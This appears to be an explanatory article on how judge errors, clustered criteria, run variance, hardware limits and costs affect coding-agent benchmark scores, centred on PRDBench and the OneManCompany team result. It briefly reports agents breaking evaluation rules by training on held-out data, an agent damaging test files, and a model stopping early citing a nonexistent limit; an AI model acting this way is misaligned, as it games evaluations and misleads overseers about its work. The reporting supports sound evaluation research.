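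The training taught the model to follow an orderly procedure as well as to give better verdicts. When checking whether one project had a clear README file, the untrained model and PRDJudge both gave the right score, but the untrained model exchanged 347 messages with its tools because it kept trying and failing to end the evaluation. PRDJudge took nine messages to list the files, read two of them, write its report and stop.

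PRDJudge reached an accuracy of 91.75% on one test set and 92.69% on another, compared with 95.83% for people. Fu and colleagues also had each judge score the same criteria three times:

| Judge | Same score in all three runs |
|---|---|
| PRDJudge | 94.19% |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.07% |
| Qwen3-Coder (480 billion parameters) | 91.95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.22% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30 billion, before fine-tuning) | 70.92% |

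Any two PRDJudge runs disagree on about 3.9% of criteria, but random changes of this size hardly affect a total score. If the changes are independent and each turns a pass into a failure or the reverse, they give the average over 1,258 criteria a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points.

Consistent mistakes are a bigger problem because they don't average out. If PRDJudge got a random 8% of its verdicts wrong each time, two runs would disagree on about 15% of criteria. They disagree on far fewer, so most of its mistakes must recur whenever it scores the same program. Running the judge three times and taking the majority verdict would not correct these repeated mistakes.

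Even a consistent bias does little harm to a comparison if it affects every system equally. Suppose the judge passes a share *a* of the faulty criteria and fails a share *b* of the working ones. A system that truly meets a share *p* then scores

a + (1 − a − b)p.

If *a* and *b* are the same for every system, the gaps between systems shrink slightly and the ranking stays the same. But suppose two systems each meet 70% of the criteria, and the judge wrongly fails 4% of the criteria the first system meets and 12% of those the second meets. Their scores are 67.2% and 61.6%. The judge's errors cause the entire 5.6-point gap, which would reappear in every rerun.

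This could happen if one system words its messages unexpectedly. In one PRDBench project, a criterion required the program to import a batch of records from a file. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, ran the program once, found that the printed text differed from what it expected, and gave 1 point. PRDJudge read the requirements document and the file template first and gave 2, as the human scorers had. A judge that scored as GPT-5.2 did here would mark down the same system repeatedly.

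A judge with an overall accuracy of 92% could still have such a bias. To detect it, people would have to score a sample of criteria from each system and estimate *a* and *b* separately for each one. They could then correct each score by solving the formula above for *p*. Qwen3-Coder is an obvious system to check, since it comes from the same family of models as PRDJudge.

### The same work with a new score

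The two versions of the PRDBench paper give a rare view of how much a change in scoring can matter. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code appear in both, with identical running times and token counts:

| | Gemini CLI, older version | Gemini CLI, newer version | Qwen Code, older version | Qwen Code, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round score | 16.35% | 11.29% | 39.59% | 39.91% |
| Seconds per project | 2,740.70 | 2,740.70 | 1,183.42 | 1,183.42 |
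| Input tokens per project | 834,125 | 834,125 | 3,108,354 | 3,108,354 |
| Lines of code per project | 362 | 1,729 | 1,183 | 2,610 |

If the new judge rescored the old programs, as the matching figures suggest, the gap between the two systems grew from 23.2 to 28.6 points with no change in the programs.

The line counts fit this explanation less well. The older figure for Qwen Code is probably a copying error, because the table gives 1,183.42 as both the number of lines and the number of seconds. Gemini CLI's count is harder to explain, though Fu and colleagues may have changed which files they counted. They may also have rerun the agents and left the old times and token counts in the table. In that case, some of the five-point drop would be ordinary variation between runs.

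Adding or removing about ten criteria changes the overall score by less than one point, so the small change in the list of criteria can't explain Gemini CLI's drop unless the wording of many other criteria also changed.

A less error-prone judge could explain it. Random mistakes pull every score towards 50%, as they may have done in the trial without fixed interfaces. Removing some of them would lower Gemini CLI's score considerably but barely change Qwen Code's, which is closer to 50%.

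Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, now uses version numbers to show which old results are still valid. If the first number changes, for example because the tasks have changed, every agent must run again. If the second changes, for example because the judge has changed, the agents' existing work only needs a new score. If the third changes, for example because the documentation was corrected, the old scores still count.

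Under these rules, replacing PRDBench's judge required rescoring the existing programs, but changing its criteria required running the agents again. The agents read the test plan while they work, so changing a criterion changes their task. A program from an old run could lose points under the new plan for not following instructions its agent never received.

### Why 1,258 criteria aren't 1,258 observations

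Even a perfect judge would leave uncertainty about whether the 50 projects represent other work. The usual measure of this is the standard error, the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of their number. About 95% of the time, the true average lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one. For a PRDBench score of 85%, counting each of the 1,258 criteria as a separate pass or failure, the standard error is

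√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,258) ≈ 0.010,

or one percentage point, which gives a margin of about 2 points in either direction.

Criteria in the same project tend to fail together, but this calculation treats them as independent. An evaluator may learn little more from 25 zeros than that this system failed at this project.

A safer method is to score each project and treat the 50 scores as the observations. If the project scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30 / √50 ≈ 4.2 points and the margin of error is about 8 points. On that assumption, the 1,258 criteria contain about as much information as 70 independent ones.

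The 30 points are an assumption because Fu and colleagues give no scores for individual projects. Results from PACE-Bench suggest that this figure is high but realistic. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* gives standard errors of 2.7 to 4.4 points for 11 combinations of model and harness on 43 tasks, which correspond to standard deviations of 18 to 29 points between tasks. With a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 30, PRDBench's margin would be 5.5 points, still well over twice the margin calculated by treating the criteria as independent.

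Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a formula that uses all the individual results but allows for these groups, or clusters:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of criteria, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every pair of different criteria *i* and *j* in the same project, counted in both orders. If two criteria in a project both score above the average or both score below it, the product of their differences from the average is positive and the error grows. If results within a project are unrelated, these products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If results within a project are always identical, each project in effect counts as one observation.

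The size of the correction depends on the benchmark. Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models on three tests that contain groups of related questions. The standard error rose by 10% on RACE-H, a reading test, but tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, another reading test.

The human check of PRDBench's first judge is another example. Agreement was 81.56% overall but had a standard deviation of 27.83 points across the 16 programs, which gives a margin of about 15 points. The first judge's true rate of agreement could therefore have been from about two thirds to well over 90%. Treating the 282 verdicts as independent would give a margin of only about 4.5 points.

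Reported margins of error often seem to be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the correct margins would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

Whether the choice of projects counts as a source of error depends on the claim being made. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Someone who only wants to know which system does better on PRDBench's 50 projects can ignore data noise. But most people use the score to predict how a system will do on their own projects, so they need the wider margin that includes data noise.

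Even the wider margin is valid only if the 50 projects are a random sample of the kind of work the scores are meant to represent. They are all Python programs, so the margin doesn't account for how differently a system might do on a mobile app.

### Comparing systems project by project

A 10-point gap between two systems can be meaningful even if each system's score has a margin of error of 8 points, because both systems built the same projects and a hard project usually lowers both scores. Suppose one system scores 90, 60 and 30 on three projects and another scores 80, 50 and 20. Their averages, 60 and 50, are both very uncertain because the scores are so spread out, but the first system scores exactly 10 points higher on every project.

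A paired comparison uses this information. It takes the difference between the two systems on each project, then calculates the average and standard error of those differences. Miller shows that the result depends on the correlation *r* between the two systems' scores:

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

For two systems on 50 projects, with a standard deviation of 30 points each, the margins are:

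| Correlation between the systems' project scores | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 (the same as an unpaired comparison) | 11.8 points |
| 0.5 | 8.3 points |
| 0.8 | 5.3 points |

A reader with only the averages can't calculate *r* and has to use the first row. On that row's assumption, the 15.48-point gap between PRDBench's highest published score and the best score in Fu and colleagues' table would exceed the margin, but most gaps between neighbouring systems would not. Publishing each system's 50 project scores would allow a paired comparison and take almost no effort.

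On PACE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of 9.3 points over GLM-5.2 is just outside the unpaired margin of 9.0. The next six models, from GLM-5.2 at 68.8 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 61.0, are too close for their averages to rank them. A paired comparison might separate some of them, since they all worked on the same 43 tasks.

A paired comparison can't make up for having very few projects. On Zero2Repo, GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of the 17 projects and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 11. Only projects that one system completed and the other didn't provide evidence of a difference between them. At best for GPT-6 Astra, there were four such projects and it completed all four. If the two systems were equally good, one of them would still win all four one time in eight, which is the chance that four coin tosses all come out the same. Researchers usually require a result that chance would produce less than one time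 in 20.

Comparing many systems also raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. The newer PRDBench table has 12 systems, which make 66 pairs. If all 12 were equally good, testing every pair at a 5% error rate would still find about three differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses this by extending the paired test to many models at once. Evaluators can first test whether the group contains any real difference, and only then compare particular pairs.

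### Running the same agent again

An agent rarely builds the same program twice. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 built one application seven times from identical instructions, and the results ranged from 10 to 17 files and from about 790 to 1,320 lines.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much such differences affect a benchmark score by running 12 combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. A company that ran its agent once could have published any score between the best and the worst.

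Half of these combinations used a temperature of 0, and their scores varied about as much as at normal settings. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at 0 a model should always pick the most likely one. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change which one is picked. PRDBench's first version used a temperature of 0.1, so it was not protected from this kind of variation either.

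One changed word can decide whether an agent solves a task. In one task, the agent had to add a feature to Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Two runs matched for the first 93 tokens of the model's reply, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked only in the file where it assumed the code would be, and later inserted its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

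Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated that, with the median variation they observed, reliably detecting a real gain of 5 points takes two runs of each agent, a gain of 2 points takes nine, and a gain of 1 point takes 36. These figures apply to 500 tasks that an agent either solves or doesn't. On 50 such tasks, the standard deviation between runs would be about three times as large, or nearly 5 points. The models they tested solved less than two thirds of the tasks, and the score of a model that solves nearly all of them can vary less between runs.

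*WatchPoint* (2026) has 50 projects, like PRDBench, but they are web projects rather than Python ones. Its simulated user sends feedback only after an agent's first attempt fails, so first attempts are made under the same conditions with or without that user. Even with the same model at a temperature of 0, 27 of the 50 projects got different scores on the two first attempts, and 113 of the 980 tasks (11.5%) changed from pass to fail or the reverse. One project's score fell from 25% to 0%, and another's rose from 0% to 25%. Such changes partly cancel out in the average across projects, but that doesn't help a user with only one project.

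In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single task in more depth, asking agents to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each and scored every program on a million flights that the agents never saw. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original code scored 0.7148.

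The standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one scored higher between 28% and 44% of the time. They estimate that confirming the differences between agents would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. These numbers don't apply to PRDBench, because averaging over 50 projects removes much of the variation in each one. They are more relevant to a company that tests two agents on one of its own projects and buys the one that scores higher.

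The highest scores in that experiment were also misleading. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, including the seven with the highest scores. Excluding all ten lowered the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the gaps between the averages. Keeping only the best of several runs can therefore favour an agent that sometimes breaks the rules.

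Repeated measurements of an unchanged agent can differ much more than this. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests how well coding agents improve other agents, and measures the starting agent again in each run. Over four or five measurements, the standard deviation of the starting agent's score was 4.5 on a version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, 14.5 on a version of Terminal-Bench, and 20.8 on PinchBench. These are rough estimates because there were so few measurements, but a 10-point improvement on either of the last two benchmarks could easily be chance.

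On PACE-Bench's requirements-document tasks, an agent's score for a task had a standard deviation of 8.77 points when the agent repeated the task, and 2.36 points when only the judge repeated its work. If scores for PRDBench's projects vary as much between runs, this variation gives the average over 50 projects a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, compared with the 4.2 points assumed above for all sources of error together.

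Most of the uncertainty in a single score would then come from the choice of projects, so running every project three times would only cut the margin from 8.3 points to 8.1. Tripling the number of projects would cut it to 4.8, but people would need 800 hours to check the 100 new projects, at eight hours each.

Extra runs help more when comparing two systems, because pairing has already removed much of the effect of the projects. With a correlation of 0.8, three runs per project would reduce the margin of error for the difference from 5.3 points to 4.4.

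Readers also need to know which sources of error a published margin covers. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of 32 web applications, ran some models three times and reports the standard deviation between runs. *EvoWeb* notes in its appendix that this figure excludes variation from the choice of applications, so very small gaps, such as the one between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, do not establish a ranking.

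### The computer the agent runs on

The score of an agent that installs software and runs tests also depends on the machine it uses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the benchmark's recommended amounts enforced as strict limits.

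Part of the reason is that a strict limit stops a run as soon as its memory use briefly spikes. The share of runs that failed because of such technical problems fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 0.5% with no limits. Raising the limits up to about three times the recommended amounts made no clear difference to the score, because most of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model began to install large software libraries or run heavy test suites, which let it solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

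Memory limits can favour one model over another, and benchmark tables rarely list them. On one statistical task, some models start by installing a full set of data-science libraries, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of gaps under 3 points unless both systems ran under the same documented conditions. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set new resource limits for version 4.0, and now gives agents eight hours for each task so that the strongest models rarely run out of time.

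Evaluators sometimes also leave out tasks because of technical problems. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it had trouble running the others. The 23 missing tasks are 4.6% of the total, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

PRDBench scores depend on the judge's computer as well as the agent's. Each test has a one-minute limit, so a correct program that needs 50 seconds on one machine would fail on another that is a third slower.

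## What does the 84.67% result of a multi-agent system on PRDBench show?

OneManCompany's 84.67% is 15.48 points above the best first-round score that Fu and colleagues published for a single agent. Measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But OneManCompany also used a newer model and add-ons, and it may have kept memory from earlier projects and been scored by a different judge. The result shows that this combination of agents and models did very well on PRDBench, but not how much of its success came from teamwork.

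### How OneManCompany builds a program

In OneManCompany, the user plays the chief executive of a simulated company whose employees are all AI agents. Each employee combines a "talent" (a package of instructions, skills and tools) with a "container" (the software that runs the agent and handles retries and messages). Because the two are separate, one employee can work in Claude Code while its manager runs in another harness. The company starts with a few managers, including a chief operating officer (COO) and a head of human resources, who finds more employees in an online "talent market". In *OneManCompany*, Yu (2026) calls the corporate language deliberate self-mockery and hopes that users will discover a better way to organise agents.

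For the expense tracker, the COO might give the design to an architect, the storage and report code to an engineer, and the final check to a reviewer. These tasks form a tree with the whole project at its root. If the reports depend on the storage code, the engineer can't start the reports until a supervisor accepts that code. If the supervisor rejects it, the system plans that part again, using what it learned from the failed attempt. By default, the matter goes to a higher supervisor after three rounds of review, and a task fails if it takes more than an hour. A task with subtasks is complete only when all of them are, so the system can't skip any.

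Yu and colleagues call this process a tree search and compare it to how game-playing programs look ahead. A chess program examines many possible moves before it makes one, whereas OneManCompany carries out one plan and makes another if a supervisor rejects the result. Yu and colleagues also describe rules that guarantee the process will end and that no two tasks will wait for each other forever. These rules don't guarantee a correct program, because a supervisor can still approve a tracker that prints the wrong total.

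For PRDBench, the human resources agent recruited a software engineer, a software architect and a code reviewer. The results table lists Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the recruits and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, for the founding agent. (In the text, Yu and colleagues call the Gemini model 2.1, probably by mistake.) They don't say which agent approved the work on PRDBench. If the founding agent did, a weaker model was supervising agents that ran a stronger one.

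### What the percentage counts

Yu and colleagues define their success rate as "the percentage of tasks successfully completed". In their table, they compare it with 12 scores from Fu and colleagues, but those scores are average pass rates over criteria.

One run of 50 projects can't produce 84.67% under that definition, because each project is worth two percentage points. Completing 42 projects gives 84%, and completing 43 gives 86%. Three pooled runs could produce it, since 127 out of 150 is 84.67%. The figure could also be a criterion score, like the baselines.

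The 84.67% is more likely to be a criterion score, because Yu and colleagues give one total cost for 50 tasks and mention no repeated runs. The best single-agent score, 69.19%, appears to be an average of the 50 projects' percentages. It can't be a simple share of the 1,258 criteria, because 870 passes would give 69.16% and 871 would give 69.24%. The 84.67% can't be one either, because 1,065 passes would give 84.66% and 1,066 would give 84.74%. Counting partial passes as half doesn't produce either figure. If both are averages over projects, they measure the same thing, and Yu and colleagues have only described theirs incorrectly.

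If their definition were correct, the team's lead would be even larger than it looks, because the share of fully completed projects cannot exceed the projects' average score. But faults in the benchmark make it unlikely that so many projects were completed perfectly. *PRDBench Experiment Results* (2026), which describes a trial of a workflow called Chorus, reports errors in the test files for project 47, a library management program. Some files have faulty indentation that stops Python from running them, and others have different names from those in the test plan. An agent would have to repair the files before its program could pass every criterion.

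### A newer model with better equipment

The closest baselines used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 69.19% in the minimal harness and 56.65% in Claude Code. OneManCompany's recruits also worked in Claude Code, so the Claude Code score is the closer match in harness, and OneManCompany scored 28 points higher. Yu and colleagues did not run Sonnet 4.6 by itself, so we can't tell how much of the gain over either baseline comes from the newer model.

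Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* (2026) tested both models in Claude Code on 21 tasks involving Next.js, a toolkit for building websites. Sonnet 4.6 solved 67% and Sonnet 4.5 solved 57%, a difference of only two tasks. Adding a file of instructions for agents, called `AGENTS.md`, made a bigger difference, raising Sonnet 4.6's score from 67% to 100% in the same harness.

Some of OneManCompany's gain could also come from better instructions rather than from dividing the work. Its engineer used a Claude Code plugin called superpowers, and its architect and reviewer came from a public collection of ready-made specialist roles. A single agent could also use the plugin, but Fu and colleagues don't mention adding it to their Claude Code baseline.

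Comparisons of Anthropic's larger Opus models show how much the effect of a new version can vary. In *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests repairs to business software, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 5.3 percentage points more of the tasks than Opus 4.5 over five runs in the same harness. The share of tasks solved in all five runs was 11.9 points higher.

*SWE-AGI* (2026) is closer to PRDBench because it has agents build whole programs from specifications. On its HTML5 task, Opus 4.6 passed all 8,221 tests, while Opus 4.5 passed 56.5%. Opus 4.6 also worked for 12.5 hours, compared with one hour for Opus 4.5, so some of its gain may come from the extra work. On the Python task, however, Opus 4.6 passed no tests, while Opus 4.5 passed 60.8%. These results don't predict Sonnet 4.6's score on PRDBench, but they show that a new model version could plausibly account for anything from a small part of the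 team's lead to all of it.

### One team for all 50 projects

OneManCompany hired its three specialists at the start of the first PRDBench project. Its normal design lets employees learn from one project to the next. After each task, an agent reviews its own work and adds a summary to its notes. After each project, the COO collects the employees' self-assessments, retry counts and the reasons work was rejected, then writes procedures that agents receive in later projects. Human resources reviews each employee every three projects, which would mean 16 reviews in a series of 50. An employee that fails three reviews in a row gets coaching, and the system replaces it if it fails again.

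If these functions were active, the team could start its last project with lessons from the previous 49. The lessons wouldn't include the judge's verdicts, but the engineer might have a note to run every command in the test plan before handing in the work. Such a note would help on all 50 projects because their test plans share a format.

This ability is useful for a company that builds many similar programs, but it would make the comparison uneven if the single agents started each project without such notes. The team's score could also depend on the order of the projects.

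Yu and colleagues say they have implemented these learning functions but not yet measured their effect. They don't report whether the functions were on during the PRDBench run or whether anyone cleared the agents' notes between projects. According to the OneManCompany README, every retrospective "becomes lasting experience", so the agents probably carry lessons forward by default, but the README contains no settings or logs for PRDBench. Publishing the projects' scores in the order the agents built them would help, since a steady rise would suggest learning, especially if single agents didn't improve over the same sequence.

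A person may also have helped choose the team. In OneManCompany, the user usually hires employees from a shortlist. Yu and colleagues report no outside intervention during the tasks, but they don't describe how they selected the employees for PRDBench. Any effect on the result is probably small, because an engineer, an architect and a reviewer are obvious choices for a software team.

### How were the programs scored?

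Yu and colleagues say that "automated scripts" evaluated the final programs. They don't mention PRDJudge, which scored the baselines, or say which version of the criteria they used. PRDJudge is public, so they could have used it and described it loosely. But if they wrote their own scorer, their results may not be comparable with the baselines.

The Chorus trial shows how much a score can depend on the scorer. The trial replaced PRDJudge with a simplified text-matching script. Claude Code running Opus without Chorus got 16 full passes, 26 partial passes and no failures on the library program's 42 criteria. Counting each partial pass as half gives the reported 69.0%, while counting only full passes gives 38.1%. According to the trial's write-up, PRDJudge could score any of the partial passes as a full pass or a failure, so the same program could score anywhere from 38.1% to 100%.

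Permission to edit the test files also affects scores. In the first version of the Chorus workflow, the agent damaged these files and its program scored 27.4%. The experimenters then made the files read-only, which also prevented the agent from repairing their faulty indentation, and the program scored 32.1%. When Opus had permission to edit the files, it repaired them without being asked. A fair comparison would give every system the same corrected files and restore the originals before scoring. Yu and colleagues don't describe how they handled this.

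### Why the team might have done better

Yu and colleagues give three reasons for the result: the system can change its plan during a project, supervisors stop bad work from reaching later tasks, and different kinds of agents can take the parts that suit them. The first two are plausible for any large program. The third probably mattered less on PRDBench, where the specialists all came from one model family and the system chose them once rather than for each project.

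Yu and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations by removing a feature, for example by keeping the initial plan unchanged or approving every result automatically. They also don't report how often supervisors rejected work. If rejections were rare, the approval step can't have repaired many faults. The system collects rejections and retries for its retrospectives, so if the logs still exist, the researchers could publish the rejection rate without rerunning the system.

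Their other examples do little to answer this question. In one, agents built a fighting game but divided the character images incorrectly. The company created a new tool for cutting up the images, which the artist and developer used to repair the game. This shows that the system can change its plan in response to a problem, but a human tester had found the fault, and PRDBench had no human tester.

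The Chorus trial suggests that a team could also help by preventing early stopping. Sonnet often stopped after two or three tasks and cited the length of the conversation, although it had plenty of turns left. OneManCompany could prevent this because it gives separate tasks to separate agents and keeps the project open until every subtask is complete. A simpler harness might do the same for a single agent by restarting it with a list of the remaining work.

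Yu and colleagues acknowledge some of the gaps, noting that PRDBench is their only quantitative evaluation and listing the contribution of each component as an open question.

### A smaller test with the same models

The Chorus trial is the closest available comparison that keeps the model the same. It ran Claude Code on project 47 with and without Chorus, using the official PRDBench prompt both times. Chorus makes the agent write a proposal, split the work into tasks and check each one before moving on.

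| Model | Claude Code alone | Claude Code with Chorus |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Sonnet | 50.0% | 36.9% |
| Haiku | 64.3% | 14–36% |

Opus did equally well with and without Chorus but took about three times as long with it. Haiku, the smallest model, spent many of its turns on the workflow and on repeated repairs. Sonnet tended to divide the project into too many tasks, 17 in one run, or to stop early.

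These results don't contradict the 84.67%. The same agent proposed, approved and checked its own work in Chorus, so the trial didn't test the independent supervision that OneManCompany provides. It also covered only one project and few runs. Haiku's 14-point lead over Sonnet without Chorus suggests that chance had a large effect. Still, the trial shows that a more organised process doesn't automatically improve the program.

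The programs produced with the first two versions of the instructions scored 27.4% and 32.1%. The third version told the agent to run specific tests from the plan before finishing each task, and its program scored 69.0%. The experimenters credit this instruction for the improvement, although the problems with the test files had also lowered the earlier scores. A single agent can follow the same instruction.

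When its only goal was to pass those tests, the agent ignored a requirement that no test covered: updating the reservation queue when someone returned a book. After the experimenters added points from the requirements document to the agent's checklist, a later version handled the queue correctly. The score stayed at 69.0%, so it did not reflect the improvement.

### The missing runs

As of December 2026, no revised paper appears to have resolved these questions, and no one appears to have independently replicated the 84.67% result. Other researchers could try to replicate it, because OneManCompany is open source and Yu invites people to experiment with it.

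The smallest useful experiment has two arms, each covering all 50 projects:

- **A single agent:** Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and the superpowers plugin. It may spend as much on each project as the team does. If it stops early, the harness tells it to check its work against the requirements and continue.
- **The original team:** the same four agents and models, with all notes and procedures from earlier projects erased before each new one.

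Both arms should use the same computer limits and the same corrected test files, and one version of PRDJudge should score all the programs. At the team's reported average of $6.91 per project, the 100 runs would cost at most about $700, not counting the judge. If the logs from April show that no lessons passed between projects, and Yu and colleagues still have the programs, PRDJudge could rescore those programs, and only the 50 single-agent runs would be needed. This would also require the original test files and computer limits to match the new ones.

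On the earlier assumptions about how scores vary, one run of each arm would measure the difference to within about five points. If the single agent scored 70% and the team 85%, most of the team's lead would come from its way of working. If the single agent scored 83%, the newer model and the plugin would explain most of the lead, and it would take several more runs to tell whether the team added anything. *BC-Bench* is a good model for those repetitions because it runs each configuration five times and warns against ranking scores from different versions of the benchmark.

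Comparing these two arms would measure the contribution of the whole team, including its manager and specialist roles. A third arm in which the supervisor approves everything would show whether the reviews help. A fourth, with memory left on, would measure the benefit of lessons from earlier projects.

Detailed logs would help explain any difference. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) argues that existing multi-agent benchmarks can't separate weak coding from duplicated work, outdated shared information and bad handovers. For example, a criterion in the expense tracker might fail because the engineer can't write the report function, or because the architect never told the engineer what the storage file would contain. The score would be the same, although only the second failure comes from how the agents work together.

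## How should success rates be compared when systems cost different amounts?

OneManCompany's run on PRDBench cost $345.59, or $6.91 per project. Yu and colleagues don't compare this with the cost of the single agents because, they write, PRDBench didn't report any cost data. But an appendix to PRDBench's March 2026 version gives the average number of tokens per project for most of the agents, along with a chart of scores against prices. The single agents' costs can be estimated from these token counts and the companies' price lists. By this estimate, the best single agent cost either less than half as much as OneManCompany or almost twice as much, depending on one assumption.

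### Why the same run can cost $3 or $13

That assumption is about repeated text. A language model stores nothing between replies, so the harness sends it the whole conversation with each request. Suppose an agent building the expense tracker starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and requirements, and the conversation grows by 1,000 tokens with each request. By the hundredth request, the conversation is 109,000 tokens long and the harness has sent 5.95 million tokens in total, 98% of which repeat text it had already sent.

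AI companies can cache text that a model has already processed and charge less when the model reads it again. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind PRDBench's best single-agent score, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a million tokens at $3 for fresh input, $3.75 for input written to the cache for five minutes ($6 for an hour), $0.30 for input read from the cache, and $15 for output. In the example, the input would cost $17.85 without caching and $2.16 with it. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching lowers the bill but not the number of tokens the model processes.

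Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate the cost of a run as

C = (I − R − W) × p(I) + R × p(R) + W × p(W) + O × p(O)

where *I* is the number of input tokens of every kind, *R* the number read from the cache, *W* the number written to it, and *O* the number of output tokens. Each *p* is the price of one token of that kind.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains that output tokens cost the most because a model has to generate them one at a time. A million Sonnet 4.5 tokens can cost from $0.30 to $15 depending on their type, so two systems that use the same number of tokens can have very different bills. *Tokenomics* (2026) found that only 53.9% of the tokens in the multi-agent software development it analysed were input, and the rest were output or reasoning. For Sonnet 4.5 in PRDBench's minimal harness, about 99% were input.

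The discount also depends on the harness and on timing. With Anthropic's models, the developer has to turn caching on. The cheaper type of cache expires five minutes after its last use, so if an agent waits ten minutes for a slow test, the developer pays to store the whole conversation again. This can happen often in a team, where agents wait for each other. But a team's separate conversations are shorter. If two agents each made half of the 100 requests in the example, each starting with 10,000 tokens, they would send 3.45 million tokens in total instead of 5.95 million.

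Researchers can also miscalculate costs by misreading the logs. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) recorded coding work in which cache reads made up 94.75% of all tokens. The input field counted only fresh input, which was 0.017% of the total. Adding up only the input and output fields would miss more than 99% of the tokens, and charging full price for every input token, including cached ones, would greatly overestimate the cost.

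### What PRDBench's single agents cost

The table below applies the price lists to the token counts from Fu and colleagues. The last column assumes that 90% of the input came from the cache. GPT-5.2 costs $1.75 per million tokens for uncached input, $0.175 for cached input and $14 for output, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2*.

| System | Score | Input tokens per project | Output tokens per project | Cost without caching | Cost with 90% cached |
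|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, minimal harness | 69.19% | 4,167,293 | 45,363 | $13.18 | $3.06 |
| Claude Code | 56.65% | 6,469,458 | 31,599 | $19.88 | $4.16 |
| GPT-5.2, minimal harness | 62.49% | 1,614,722 | 20,244 | $3.11 | $0.82 |

For Sonnet 4.5 in the minimal harness, the calculation for the last column, in millions of tokens, is

(0.417 × $3) + (3.751 × $0.30) + (0.0454 × $15) ≈ $3.06.

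Anthropic has charged these prices for Sonnet 4.5 since at least October 2025. The 90% is a guess, but a cautious one if caching was on. If about 95% of the input was read from the cache, as in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, and the rest was written to it, the cost would be about $2.65. The appendix doesn't state whether caching was on or whether the price chart accounts for it.

OneManCompany's recruits worked in Claude Code, which normally uses caching, so the $6.91 probably includes the caching discount. If so, the last column is the fairer comparison. By that measure, the team cost about 2.3 times as much as the best single agent, 1.7 times as much as Claude Code alone, and eight times as much as GPT-5.2. If the minimal harness didn't use caching, its actual bill was nearly twice the team's, but caching would have lowered it without changing the programs. The best single agent is cheaper than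 the team if at least 56% of its input comes from the cache.

The team's recruits used Sonnet 4.6, which costs the same per token as Sonnet 4.5. Yu and colleagues don't split the $345.59 by agent or type of token, so we can't tell how much of it paid for planning and review.

A bigger budget alone might not have raised the older model's score to the team's. With caching, Claude Code's two rounds on PRDBench would have cost about $8.27 per project in total, more than the team spent. Claude Code still reached only 70.25%, even with the judge's report to guide its repairs.

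### Four ways to compare

The simplest fair comparison gives every system the same budget. With a limit of $3 per project, the harness would stop each agent once it had spent $3, and the judge would score whatever was in the folder. The average costs in the table don't show how a system would score under that limit. An agent that averages $3.06 might spend $1 on an easy project and $10 on a hard one, so the limit would cut off its work on hard projects and probably lower its score.

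Comparing systems at a single budget can also favour one of them. Suppose a single agent completes 50% of projects with $2 per project and 60% with $10. A team completes 30% with $2, because it spends much of the money on planning, but 75% with $10. Plotting each system's success rate against budget shows where the ranking changes. Evaluators don't need a new run for every point on the curve, because the harness can save a copy of the program each time the system has spent another dollar, and the judge can score the copies later. The resulting curve is less accurate for systems that adjust their work to their budget, since a team told that it has only $2 might skip the planning.

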